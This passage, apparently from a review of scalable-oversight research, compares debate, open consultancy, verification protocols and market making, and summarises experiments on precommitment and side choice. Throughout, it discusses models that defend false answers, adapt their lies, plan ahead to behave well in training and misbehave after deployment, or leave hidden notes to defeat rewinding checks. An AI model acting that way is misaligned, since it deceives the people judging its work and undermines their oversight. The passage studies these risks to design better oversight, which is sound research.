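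Thinking first also lets the model find the timestamp bug before it commits to an answer, so it doesn't have to defend an honest mistake. But changing the order doesn't help on questions where *c_i* is higher than *c_c*, because the model still gets a higher reward for reasoning its way to the false answer.

### Two replies

A debate researcher who commented on *Open consultancy* objected that none of this is specific to consultancy. In real debate training, the reward for winning should also shape how the model chooses its answer. The model would pick the answer it thought most likely to win, then debate it against the runner-up. Before choosing, it could also sample many chains of thought and see which answers they reach.

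The researcher also explained why experiments use 50/50 assignment, which was never meant as a practical way to get answers. If the model picks its own side, a judge can score well just by deferring to an accurate model, so a comparison with debate would reveal little about either method. Random 50/50 assignment gives the judge no information about which side is right, so any accuracy above 50% must come from what the judge hears or already knows. The researcher expected the problem to return once models choose their own sides in practice, because judges may stop paying attention to a model that is usually right. Focusing supervision on the cases where the model errs would bring the odds back towards 50/50.

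Roger agreed that debate has the same benefits when its outcome is a training reward, and said he hadn't really considered that. He accepted 50/50 consultancy as a baseline for debugging debate. But he thought people who want to know how to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative.

He conceded less about reasoning first. He replied that sampling chains of thought is often a good way to produce the case for the correct answer, but may be a terrible way to produce the case for the incorrect one. If a model does the account sum correctly 95% of the time, a debater arguing for a wrong total has to run it about twenty times to get one, and the sum it then shows the judge contains a mistake. That debater would therefore need some post-hoc justification as well.

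Roger had already suggested showing the judge an open consultant's chain of thought alongside two ordinary debaters, who may argue about that reasoning. He thought that for some tasks the consultant's reasoning would be much better evidence than the debaters' speeches, so much so that it would be odd to call the result a debate. He also proposed "distilled debate", in which a model predicts how a debate would end and the developer takes the prediction as the answer. This averages out the judge's noise and keeps the benefit of rebuttal, but people can no longer follow how the decision was reached.

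Akbir Khan, who works on debate, objected to the model's assumption that an argument has a fixed convincingness. The same argument, he wrote, can persuade a judge in a consultancy and fail in a debate. He could write a plausible proof that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one would accept it. In a debate the judge has to choose between them, so the probabilities for the two sides must add up to 1. Consultancy has no such constraint, and Khan saw no reason to believe that *c_c* would be higher than *c_i*. If *c_c* is lower, he argued, ordinary consultancy is clearly better, because a scheming model that picks its own side will take every chance to mislead.

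The √3 example doesn't quite refute Roger. If the true proof leaves judges 92% sure and the false one leaves them 90% sure, they can hardly tell the two apart, yet a speaker that knows both numbers will still choose the true one. If the numbers are reversed, it will choose the false one just as reliably, and a small slip in presentation could reverse them when nobody is there to point out the bad step.

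Both men could appeal to the same experiment. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that selecting for persuasive arguments helped consultants with the wrong answer relatively more than those with the right one. Roger had already argued in the original post that the right answer was still much more convincing afterwards, and he expected its lead to grow when measured in log odds. For instance, if the right side goes from 90% to 99% and the wrong side from 70% to 90%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to nine, but in log odds it grows from about 1.3 to 2.4.

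Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues assigned models the sides to argue and got mixed results. On a version of their score that runs from −2 to 2, consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, so the truth had an advantage on average. But debate scored about 1.4, and the judge scored 1.24 with no help. They suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge, GPT-4o mini, easier to manipulate. The experiment used only 100 grade-school maths problems, and the averages don't show in how many of them the lie had the advantage.

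Replying to Khan, Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very smart AIs, especially if they gain little from thinking out loud, because how arguments interact often matters. He said that when this begins to matter, and for which tasks, is an empirical question. He also said he may have overstated the case against ordinary consultancy, but still thought developers should be able to identify the questions on which a judge has no signal. Khan thought open consultancy was a better baseline for AI control, the study of how to use models safely when they may be trying to cause harm, because the danger there comes more from scheming and a limited audit budget than from a gap in expertise.

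Letting the model choose its side leaves some problems that debate also has. Training discourages a lie only after the model has told it and received less reward, which is too late if a few lies are enough to cause a catastrophe. Training can also reinforce only the arguments that the model tries, so a scheming model that never makes a good case for the truth will never learn that doing so gets more reward.

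### Checks that don't depend on persuasion

Khan's objection applies as long as the reward depends on how convincing a lone speaker sounds. Zhang and colleagues proposed a procedure in 2026 that still uses a lone speaker but bases the reward only on checks that each have a known limit on how often they pass a false claim.

The person starts with an evidence value of 1. Passing a check that false claims pass at most half the time doubles the value, while passing one that they pass at most 99% of the time raises it by about 1%. Failing a check sets the value to zero. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, the person accepts a claim only when the value reaches 20. For a false claim, the gains from passing checks at most offset the drops to zero, so the value can't grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most one in 20, however cleverly the model answers.

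Verification is slow when each check is unlikely to find an error. If a conference schedule has 100 requirements and one conflict, a random check finds the conflict 1% of the time, so the organiser needs 299 passes in a row to keep the chance of accepting the flawed schedule below 5%. If she carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, she needs 332. With that many checks, there is almost no guarantee that she will accept a sound schedule, since a single mistake could make her reject it. A wrong matrix product is much easier to catch, because a quick random test exposes it at least half the time. Under the human error rates that Zhang and colleagues assume, five such tests accept a wrong product less than 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time.

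The organiser may also want to follow up on something the model said, but the model can steer her towards harmless entries. Zhang and colleagues allow follow-ups if she reserves a fixed share of her questions for random checks. If that share is half, each passed check provides about half as much evidence.

The model may revise its answer, but the revised answer starts a new review from the beginning. This lets an honest model correct a mistake instead of defending it, but it also gives a dishonest model another try. The guarantee covers only a single review. After 14 independent reviews of false claims, each with a 5% risk of accepting the claim, the chance that at least one gets through could be as high as 51%.

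Zhang and colleagues also ran a looser version, in which a second language model questioned the first without fixed checks or a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, convinced the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to accept 12 of 198. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. On a harder exam, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong ones unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. The right and wrong answers were to different questions, so these figures don't measure *c_c* and *c_i*, but they show a verifier favouring errors on questions too hard for it.

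The conference organiser checks against records that already exist. In other tasks the model supplies the details, and it could change them from one check to the next. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers computations that rely on many human judgments or database look-ups, with a single model reporting the results. Like the protocol with the 99 papers, the paper's method works only if a few wrong judgments can't change the outcome. If a false outcome needs more than 5% of the judgments to be wrong, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the model must first send a checksum, a short code computed from its full list of answers, and then prove that the answers it gives match the checksum. No such method works efficiently when the outcome depends on every judgment.

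*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gets the same effect without a checksum. The developer saves the model's state just after it has worked out its list of answers, asks for one entry, then restores the saved state and asks for another. As in cross-examination, the model can't fit one reply to another, but this method doesn't need an honest opponent to choose the questions. In a test where a simple classifier of handwritten digits stood in for the human judge, the procedure needed about 76 judgments to check computations that used up to 67 million. The guarantee fails if the model can leave itself notes somewhere the developer doesn't rewind.

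## Market making, where the arguing model commits to no answer

Market making lets the arguing model change its story any number of times, and often rewards it for doing so, whereas cross-examination, checksums and rewinding all stop a model from doing this.

Hubinger's procedure in *AI safety via market making* involves a human judge and two models, which he calls M and Adv (for "adversary"). For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

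1. M reads the question and any arguments so far, and predicts the probability that the human will end up giving to "yes".
2. Adv, which can also query M, writes the argument that it expects to change M's prediction most.
3. M reads the new argument and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until M's predictions stop changing or the rounds run out.
4. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

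Let *p*ₜ be M's prediction in round *t*, and *h* the human's final probability. Training tries to make these two losses as small as possible:

- M's loss: −*h* log *p*ₜ − (1 − *h*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)
- Adv's loss: −|*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|

M's loss is smallest when its prediction equals *h*, and Adv's is smallest when its argument moves that prediction as far as possible in either direction. Hubinger describes Adv informally as trying to make the human think something that M didn't predict. But the human answers only once, at the end, so Adv's loss uses M's next prediction in place of the human's view.

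A run on the payments program might go as follows, where Adv's reward is its loss with the sign reversed.

| Round | M's prediction | Adv's argument | M's next prediction | Adv's reward | M's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | The program credits two payments with the same timestamp to one invoice | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.15 | The bank never sends two payments with the same timestamp | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
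| 3 | 0.60 | The bank's records show 40 such pairs last month | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.05 | The program passes all 400 tests | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The human reads all four arguments and gives "yes" a probability of 0.05. M's opening prediction received the largest penalty, so over many such runs M should learn to predict about 0.05 from the start. The developer then discards Adv and uses M alone to answer questions.

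The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 30 cents and pays $1 if the human says no. A trader who knows an argument that would raise the chance of "no" to 85% can buy 100 shares for $30, make the argument, and hold shares worth $85. Once nobody can profit this way, the price reflects every argument that anyone could make.

For open-ended questions, M gives a probability to every answer the human might write, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. Adv's reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between M's new and old predictions, which measures how poorly the old prediction approximates the new one.

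### Nobody has a position to defend

Adv would have lost in round 2 under the debate rule that a debater who switches arguments loses. In market making, it earned 0.45 for a false claim about the bank and another 0.55 for exposing that claim. Adv commits to no answer and argues for whichever side M currently underrates.

M does state an answer before it sees any argument, and the developer scores that answer. But M can't improve its score by defending 0.70. The first loss of 1.16 stays the same whatever M says later, and repeating 0.70 in round 2 would have added another 1.16 instead of 0.25. So M has a reason to get its first answer right, but no reason to keep it. If M has missed the timestamp bug, it gains nothing by hiding the mistake, and Adv earns a reward for finding it.

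Market making does nothing to prevent adaptive lies, though. Hubinger relies on the next round to correct them, and he adds cross-examination. In each round, Adv can question the copy of itself that wrote the previous argument or inspect that copy's internal workings. If the copy from round 2 reveals that it knew about the bank's records, the human should disregard its claim, and M's prediction should fall back to about 0.15. Hubinger hopes that M will eventually learn that such lies get caught and stop reacting to them, so that Adv will gain nothing by lying.

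The correction has to come before the run ends. If the run had stopped after round 2, the human would probably have leaned towards approving the program.

### Why Adv must not plan ahead

Adv must optimise only for its reward in the current round, a property Hubinger calls per-step myopia. Suppose M starts at 50% for "yes", and there are ten facts for "yes" and ten for "no", each of which doubles or halves the odds. A myopic Adv presents all ten facts for "no" at once, which takes M to about 0.1% and earns Adv about 0.5. In the next round it presents the ten facts for "yes" and earns another 0.5, so the human has seen all twenty facts after two rounds.

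To maximize its total reward, Adv would present one fact at a time, alternating between the sides. As long as M takes each fact at face value, its prediction swings between 50% and 33%, and Adv earns about 3.3 over twenty rounds. If the procedure stops after six rounds, the human has seen only six of the twenty facts.

Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* describes an older scheme with the same problem. Grace imagines hiring someone who knows a lot about a yes-or-no question but might show you only part of the evidence. You can verify what you're shown, but you can't tell what is missing. She suggests paying the informant every time you change your mind within a set period. An informant who wants to earn the most must leave you with the right conclusion, because otherwise showing you the remaining evidence would change your mind again and earn another payment.

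Repeated payment affects a seller's incentive to hide information. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which one fact raises the apparent chance of an event from 10% to 40%, and a second fact lowers it to 20%. A seller paid only once, based on how useful the information looks at the time, earns more by hiding the second fact. If another round follows, the second fact is worth money too.

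In Grace's scheme, the buyer is the one who must commit in advance. Otherwise, a buyer who was persuaded by the evidence could avoid the fee by denying that they had changed their mind. Grace proposes that buyers bind themselves to act on their stated belief when the period ends, or to bet on it.

Hubinger reports that Paul Christiano eventually judged the scheme untenable, because a liar who plans ahead would split the evidence into ever smaller pieces. Hubinger sees the need for myopia, or not planning ahead, as more of an advantage. Debate needs a form of it too, since a debater that cares about future debates might behave well in training so that the developer deploys it, and misbehave afterwards. To rule that out, an overseer must determine how far ahead the debater is planning. For market making, the overseer only has to detect whether Adv is planning over several steps, which Hubinger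 suspects is easier. He would have a human, assisted by M, estimate the probability that each model is planning ahead, and add that estimate to the model's loss.

### Whether the predictions settle on the truth

In the comments on Hubinger's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that Adv might do better by never letting M settle. In his example, the question is how many coins in a set landed heads. Say there are 1,000 coins and 600 are heads. M and Adv can see them all, but the human sees only the coins Adv reveals, one per round, and assumes half of the rest are heads.

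The human therefore starts at 500. Each coin that Adv reveals moves the human's answer by 0.5, and M's prediction by about as much. If Adv reveals ten coins at random, the human ends up at 501 on average, so M's best opening prediction is 501, even though M has access to the right answer, 600. Adv earns about 0.5 in every round. If M reported 600 in every round, Adv would earn nothing.

Shah added that Adv could sometimes reveal a random coin and sometimes say nothing, which would keep M's prediction from settling and give Adv a positive average reward at every step. He thought even a myopic Adv would choose this over a strategy that let the prediction settle. Hubinger replied that this Adv wouldn't be myopic in his sense, because a myopic Adv treats M as fixed and picks the best argument for the current round, without considering how its own strategy has shaped M's predictions.

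Shah asked how anyone would train such a model. Hubinger suggested oversight, cross-examination, and reinforcement learning that rewards each step separately, which at least gives Adv no incentive to plan. He said it was still pretty unknown whether that would work. Shah guessed that, even with unlimited data, training would not lead M to report the truth in the coin example. He contrasted this with debate, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In that case, he thought one could prove that training a model against itself reaches an equilibrium.

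Hubinger's definition deals with an Adv that exploits M's uncertainty, but it doesn't shorten the human's task. Ten revealed heads would raise the human's answer only to 505, so no choice of coins could bring it to 600 in ten rounds.

Market making may also have no stable answer. Whenever M predicts the human well, Adv can earn a reward by finding a different argument that makes the prediction wrong. Suppose a list of 100 numbers adds up to 1,000. Adv could argue that two numbers picked at random were 20 and 30, which implies a total of about 2,500, when it had actually picked two of the largest. If this shifts the human's estimate even slightly, Adv earns a reward. Hubinger answered that M will learn to disregard this trick if another argument can undo it. Shah accepted this only for cases where all the necessary arguments fit into the transcript.

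Even a stable prediction can be wrong. One commenter imagined an opening argument that persuades the human to give an extreme answer and read nothing further, after which M's prediction would never change. Another asked what M would do with a question that takes people far longer to settle than anything in its training. For example, an educated person in 1690 might have asked whether liberal democracy was a good idea, and people still argue about the reasons. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, M would learn to predict whatever the human believed at that point.

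Hubinger said he would continue each training run until the predictions stopped changing, but couldn't say how M would then handle slower questions. He also conceded that some bad arguments might convince people more than any good one, even after they had heard every counterargument. He still thought, without much confidence, that market making would give better results than debate, because it covers every persuasive position and a debate covers only two.

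### How hard a question the method can answer

Shah's doubts about the coins were part of a broader argument that market making can answer only a much easier class of questions than debate can. A debate judge has to decide which of two arguments is better, whereas the human in market making has to reach the right answer from the arguments alone. Shah compared debate to the complexity class PSPACE and market making to NP, the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

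If a human who can add only two numbers at a time has to judge the sum of 1,024 numbers, debaters can keep halving the list, as with the count of primes, and reach a single number after ten steps. In market making, the human has no reason to believe Adv's claim about the sum of half the list, so the transcript would need to include all 1,023 additions.

Hubinger responded by letting Adv cite M's own predictions. Adv might argue that the total is 5,200 because M predicts 2,500 for the first half and 2,700 for the second. The human checks only that 2,500 and 2,700 add up to 5,200, and ignores any argument that doesn't have this form. For a list with one number, Adv can show the number, so M has to get it right. M then has to get lists of two right, because otherwise Adv could cite M's correct answers for the parts. The same reasoning extends to lists of any length, so a fully trained M gives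 the right total immediately.

With this change, M can revise its answer freely during a run, but if its answer for the whole list conflicts with its answers for the two halves, Adv can exploit the conflict. M's predictions on other questions now work like the supporting claims that a committed debater has to stand by.

Shah objected that the human would be trusting M on questions the human can't check. Early in training, M's answers are often wrong, and Adv could cite one wrong answer to justify another. Adv could also argue in a circle, justifying 8 − 5 = 2 by citing M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and 2 + 5 = 8 by citing M's prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. The human would catch this with small numbers, but perhaps not with equations too long to check. In a debate, the opponent can point out a short circle because the judge can see the whole chain of argument.

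Another commenter expected correct answers to spread from simple cases to harder ones during training, since a half-trained M is more likely to be right about short lists. Shah agreed that this could work for arithmetic but thought that for most questions nobody could say what the simpler case was. Errors also accumulate. If M gets each of the 1,023 additions right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the total is right only about 36% of the time.

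In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) extended the list argument to computations in general. The human accepts an argument only if it shows one step of a computation and cites M's prediction about the rest. This lets market making reach EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. If arguments can also contain pointers to texts too long for the human to read, market making reaches R, which covers every yes-or-no question a computer can settle in finite time.

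These proofs assume that M is perfect and that the human knows it. One reader objected that nobody can build a machine that solves such hard problems, so the proofs show nothing about the safety of the models that developers will train. Another replied that it still helps to know the goal of training. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger proved the same EXP result for amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model, so the result is not unique to market making.

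### Rewarding only the arguments that last

In Hubinger's version, Adv keeps the 0.45 it earned for the false claim about the bank. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a more general scheme that would take it away. Copies of the same AI take turns adding information, and after each turn the developer records what the human would decide. Once no copy expects to gain by adding more, the human looks back over everything and estimates how much each contribution improved the decision, minus its cost. The false claim would then score below zero, because it moved the reviewer towards approving a faulty program.

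The number of turns has to be open-ended. If the copies knew which would speak last, they could collude to raise their total reward. With no fixed last turn, an extra copy could always earn something by exposing them.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that with perfect players, the first copy says something that no later copy can gain by adding to, and the rest stay silent. This restores some of the pressure that committing to an answer creates. The first copy can't be held to an answer, but its reward depends on what the human thinks of its contribution after hearing all the others, so it should say only what the human will still accept at that point.

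A true statement can fail that test if it costs too much to defend. Suppose a reviewer believes that the payments program works, and one copy could easily report a trial in which the program failed. Another copy could just as easily reply that the trial used old settings. Only a month-long audit would show that the program fails with the current settings too, and the audit costs more than the better decision is worth, so the first copy never mentions the failed trial. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the harm from such omissions can't exceed the cost of defending the truth, but they haven't yet.

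### Tests with language models

In 2020, Hubinger called for experiments to test whether this training makes a language model better at predicting what people will think after hearing the relevant arguments. No one seems to have run them yet. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* describes a toy version that Holmes built for a 2024 course. He found that openly available models could play the roles, but he didn't implement the training steps or evaluate how well the method worked.

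*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) ran complete market-making cycles with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The same model played both roles. As M, it gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. As the trader, it wrote one sentence to raise or lower that probability as much as possible. Each run ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The study compared the accuracy of M's first and last answers on five sets of questions about common misconceptions, everyday knowledge and ethics.

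The Qwen models improved most, with average accuracy gains of 6 to 10 percentage points depending on the test. Qwen 8B gained between 11 and 18 points. Average changes ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7 for the GPT models, and from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 5 for the Llama models. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse on four of the five tests. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but are still uncertain enough to change their answers. They also report accuracy up to 8 points higher than with debate, although in some configurations debate produced larger gains over its own starting point.

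A binding commitment would have held M to its first answer, so these figures give a rough idea of what M gains from being free to revise. They don't show how much of the gain came from the trader, because M might also have corrected itself if the researchers had simply asked it to think again. The stopping rule was also loose. It would count a run as settled if M's estimates were 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64, even though M had just switched from "no" to "yes" and its estimate was still rising.

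The experiment also leaves out most of Hubinger's design. Gho and colleagues prompted the models but didn't train them, so neither loss function affected what M or the trader did. There was no human whose final view M had to predict. M gave its own opinion on the question, which the researchers compared with a known answer. They instructed the trader not to make up information but included no cross-examination to catch it if it did. They say they assumed both models would act in good faith and haven't explored how the method works with a deceptive one.

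## Experiments that vary who chooses the answer and whether it can change

The claim that precommitment is crucial to debate goes back to a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, which used handwritten digits to compare a liar who could change the lie with one who couldn't. Most later experiments instead varied who chose the answer and kept that answer fixed once the argument began.

### A liar who must name the digit first

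Two computer players see an image from MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of the digits 0 to 9. The judge can't see the image. One player is honest, and the other tries to make the judge pick a wrong digit. They take turns showing the judge one pixel at a time until it has seen four, or six in a longer version. They can show only pixels that have ink on them and can't lie about what a pixel looks like, so the dishonest player can mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show.

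The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with four random pixels and 59.4% with six. In a sample game that OpenAI published, the liar shows pixels along a curve at the bottom of the image to make the digit look like a 6. The honest player responds with pixels from the top right, where most 6s have no ink.

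In the version with precommitment, the liar names a digit before either player shows a pixel. At the end, the judge compares only its scores for that digit and the true one. In the version without precommitment, the liar never names a digit. The judge picks whichever of the ten digits it scores highest, and the liar wins if that pick is wrong. The table gives the share of images on which the honest player won.

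| Pixels shown | First to move | Liar free to adapt | Liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A liar that committed to a random digit would be easy to beat. To model a liar that picks well, the researchers played nine games on each image, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the lies worked. The honest player had to defeat all nine lies to win, but it knew in each game which lie it was facing.

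Both players chose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations of a game, here 10,000 for each move, and favours the moves that turn out best. The search sometimes blunders, and the honest player could blunder in any of nine games. If it played 98% of its games without a blunder, it would get through all nine only 83% of the time. The researchers reduced this problem by playing three games for each lie and averaging the results. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate was a little lower, at 83.8% with four pixels and 87.7% with six.

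With four pixels, commitment cut the liar's share of wins from about 40% to 15%. It also made the order of play matter much less. Moving second raised the win rate by 17 percentage points for a liar who could adapt, but by only about three for a liar who had committed. The version with precommitment does much better on the test that Kovařík and Carey later proposed, which reverses the order of argument. Part of the advantage of moving second may come from having fewer moves left to search.

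But the columns differ in two ways. The committed liar can't adapt, and the judge compares two digits instead of ten. Suppose the image shows a 4, and after the last pixel the judge ranks 9 first, 4 second and 7 third. A liar who had played for 7 all along would lose under the two-digit rule and win under the ten-digit rule, without adapting. The liar's inability to adapt therefore can't account for all of the gain of about 25 points.

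A liar who was free to name a digit at the last moment would have named 9, but such a liar has as much freedom as possible, because it makes no claim until all the evidence has been shown. In most arguments a liar has to make some claim sooner, so the gap in the table is probably larger than the benefit of holding an ordinary liar to a first answer. A cleaner experiment would have the judge compare two digits every time and let some of the liars change their digit after, say, the second pixel.

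The number of digits also affects another comparison, in which Irving and colleagues describe debate as raising accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The judge chose among ten digits without debate and between two with debate, although in the debate it also faced an opponent trying to fool it.

Some lies worked even when the liar had committed to them. Most of these were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Much of the ink in a 5 could also belong to an 8. Making the liar commit doesn't help here, because the honest player would have to show a blank spot where an 8 has ink, and the rules allow players to show only pixels with ink.

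The players can also consult the judge itself thousands of times before each move, an advantage debaters rarely have. Because the players don't use words, the liar makes no supporting claims that the judge could check for contradictions.

Irving and colleagues built a version for people that does use words. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it shows before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest debater might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who can't admit the eye is there, says the photograph shows a dog playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.

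Irving and colleagues played informally and reported that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how to play, but they left formal experiments for later.

### Two answers and an assigned side

Most of the later experiments used language models and questions with two possible answers. Like a choice between "cat" and "dog", such questions leave the liar only one false answer, so these experiments can't compare a fixed lie with an adaptive one. They can show what happens when the experimenter or the model chooses the side.

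In their 2024 experiments, Khan and colleagues chose which answer each model argued for. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read, and each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked the quotations. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help.

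The researchers also made the speakers more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

The result for consultants depends partly on how sides were assigned. Each consultant argued once for each answer, so one who always convinced the judge would have brought the judge's accuracy to 50%. Models that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. If a consultant with that accuracy had argued for its own answer and always convinced the judge, the judge would have been right 92.5% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how accurate a judge is when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, but not how often a consultant would choose the wrong answer itself.

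In the same year, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. On three tasks, the debaters had a source text that the judge couldn't see. On five others, which ranged from school mathematics to graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth task used college-level questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images.

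When sides were assigned, judges reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy on all three types of task. Compared with judging alone, debate helped all but the weakest judge when there was a hidden source text. Without one, it helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues also compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with debates in which the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before replying. A liar who speaks second still can't change the answer, but can fit the supporting claims to what the honest debater has just said. Judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats.

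That average could still hide an effect of speaking order, because the second speaker was honest in about half the debates. Suppose judges were right 90% of the time when the honest debater spoke second and 70% of the time when the liar did. The average would be 80%, the same as if order made no difference.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve came from a test of common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had interpreted it in a way that supported the assigned answer. Although these debaters couldn't change their answer, they could choose what it meant, like the debater in the 2019 experiments who used "displacement" in two senses. The other twelve debates came from a logic test, and the judge made a logical error in eleven of them, often after the honest debater had pointed out the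 flaw in the other side's argument.

### The side a model believes

In the same study, the researchers approximated the arrangement Roger proposed in *Open consultancy* by selecting the sessions in which the assigned answer happened to match the model's own. For open debate, they used the existing debates and labelled the debater whose answer matched the model's own as the protagonist. The model's own answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden source text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

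Judges accepted a wrong answer from a consultant much more often than from a protagonist. Kenton and colleagues report that judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, judges rejected many more wrong answers, but also somewhat more right ones.

An example with invented percentages shows why this matters. Suppose the model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. After a consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. After a debate, it accepts 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

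| | Correct verdicts | False endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 83 | 13 |
| Open debate | 79 | 8 |

Consultancy gives more correct verdicts than debate, because most of the model's answers are right and the judge mostly agrees with the model, but the judge catches more of the model's mistakes in debate. Similarly, in the real results, open consultancy was at least as accurate overall as open debate, but judges in open debate were much better at noticing when the model was wrong. A developer who uses the verdicts for training might therefore still prefer debate.

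The model had given its own answers, though, without knowing that it would have to convince anyone. When it argued, it got the same instructions as for any assigned side, including a reminder that the main aim was to win, "not absolute honesty". So the results show what happens when the side a model argues for is also the one it believes, but they can't show which side it would pick if it wanted to win.

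The selection also makes it hard to tell whether belief affects how well a model argues. Judges did worse against a consultant that believed its wrong answer than against one assigned a wrong answer regardless of its beliefs. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a question that Gemini 1.5 Pro gets wrong is probably hard for the judge too, though sincere belief might make a model more convincing.

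Both 2024 studies used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Neither study trained its models to win. Kenton and colleagues point out that the developers had trained these models to be honest, among other things, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers than models trained to win.

### Choosing the side the judge seems to like

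In 2025, Carro and colleagues asked models to choose a side before arguing and told them the goal was to persuade the judge. The questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

To find out what four models believed, the researchers asked them each question several times, then asked it again in different words. They started with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which all four models stayed consistent when the wording changed. Then they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. For a model that put doing one's duty above retribution, for example, they described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. Finally, they asked the model which side it wanted to defend.

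When the researchers didn't describe the judge, the models rarely chose a side they had argued against before. When the researchers did describe the judge, all four models switched sides much more often. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned their beliefs more readily in consultancy, where nobody would argue back, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o did so more readily in debate.

The judge in the description didn't exist, and the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, all four models did better before this judge when they defended what they believed. They also won more consultancies when they argued for their own beliefs, whether they had picked the side or the researchers had assigned it.

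So models that were free to choose often gave up the side they would have argued more persuasively. Roger's proposal relies on training to correct such mistakes, but Carro and colleagues didn't train their models. The experiment does show that a model's choice of side can be evidence about its assessment of the judge as well as the question.

It is less clear that the models argued better when they believed what they were saying. Haiku chose the same side of a question in about 78% of its verdicts after consultancies and 85% after debates, even though different models were arguing. Carro and colleagues conclude that Haiku's own beliefs probably had a large influence on its verdicts. If Haiku shared the debaters' beliefs, it would tend to favour them when they argued for those beliefs, even if their arguments were no better.

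Another result fits this suspicion. A separate model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments that a single model had written for and against its own beliefs, without being told which were which. It rated the arguments against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one doesn't believe may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments. In their October 2026 study, they measured the judges' beliefs before the debates, which makes it possible to separate the two explanations.

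Carro and colleagues also found that the order of speaking mattered, unlike Kenton and colleagues. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. Having the last word may explain this, since the first speaker can't reply to it. But the first speaker was also always the model that had chosen its side, while the second had to take the other one. If the first speaker chose a side to please the judge in the description, it may have left its opponent with the side that Haiku preferred. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

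Because the questions had no correct answers, the researchers couldn't measure accuracy or false endorsements. Their results can't show whether the freedom to choose a side makes judges more or less accurate.

### Critics that choose a side and have to keep it

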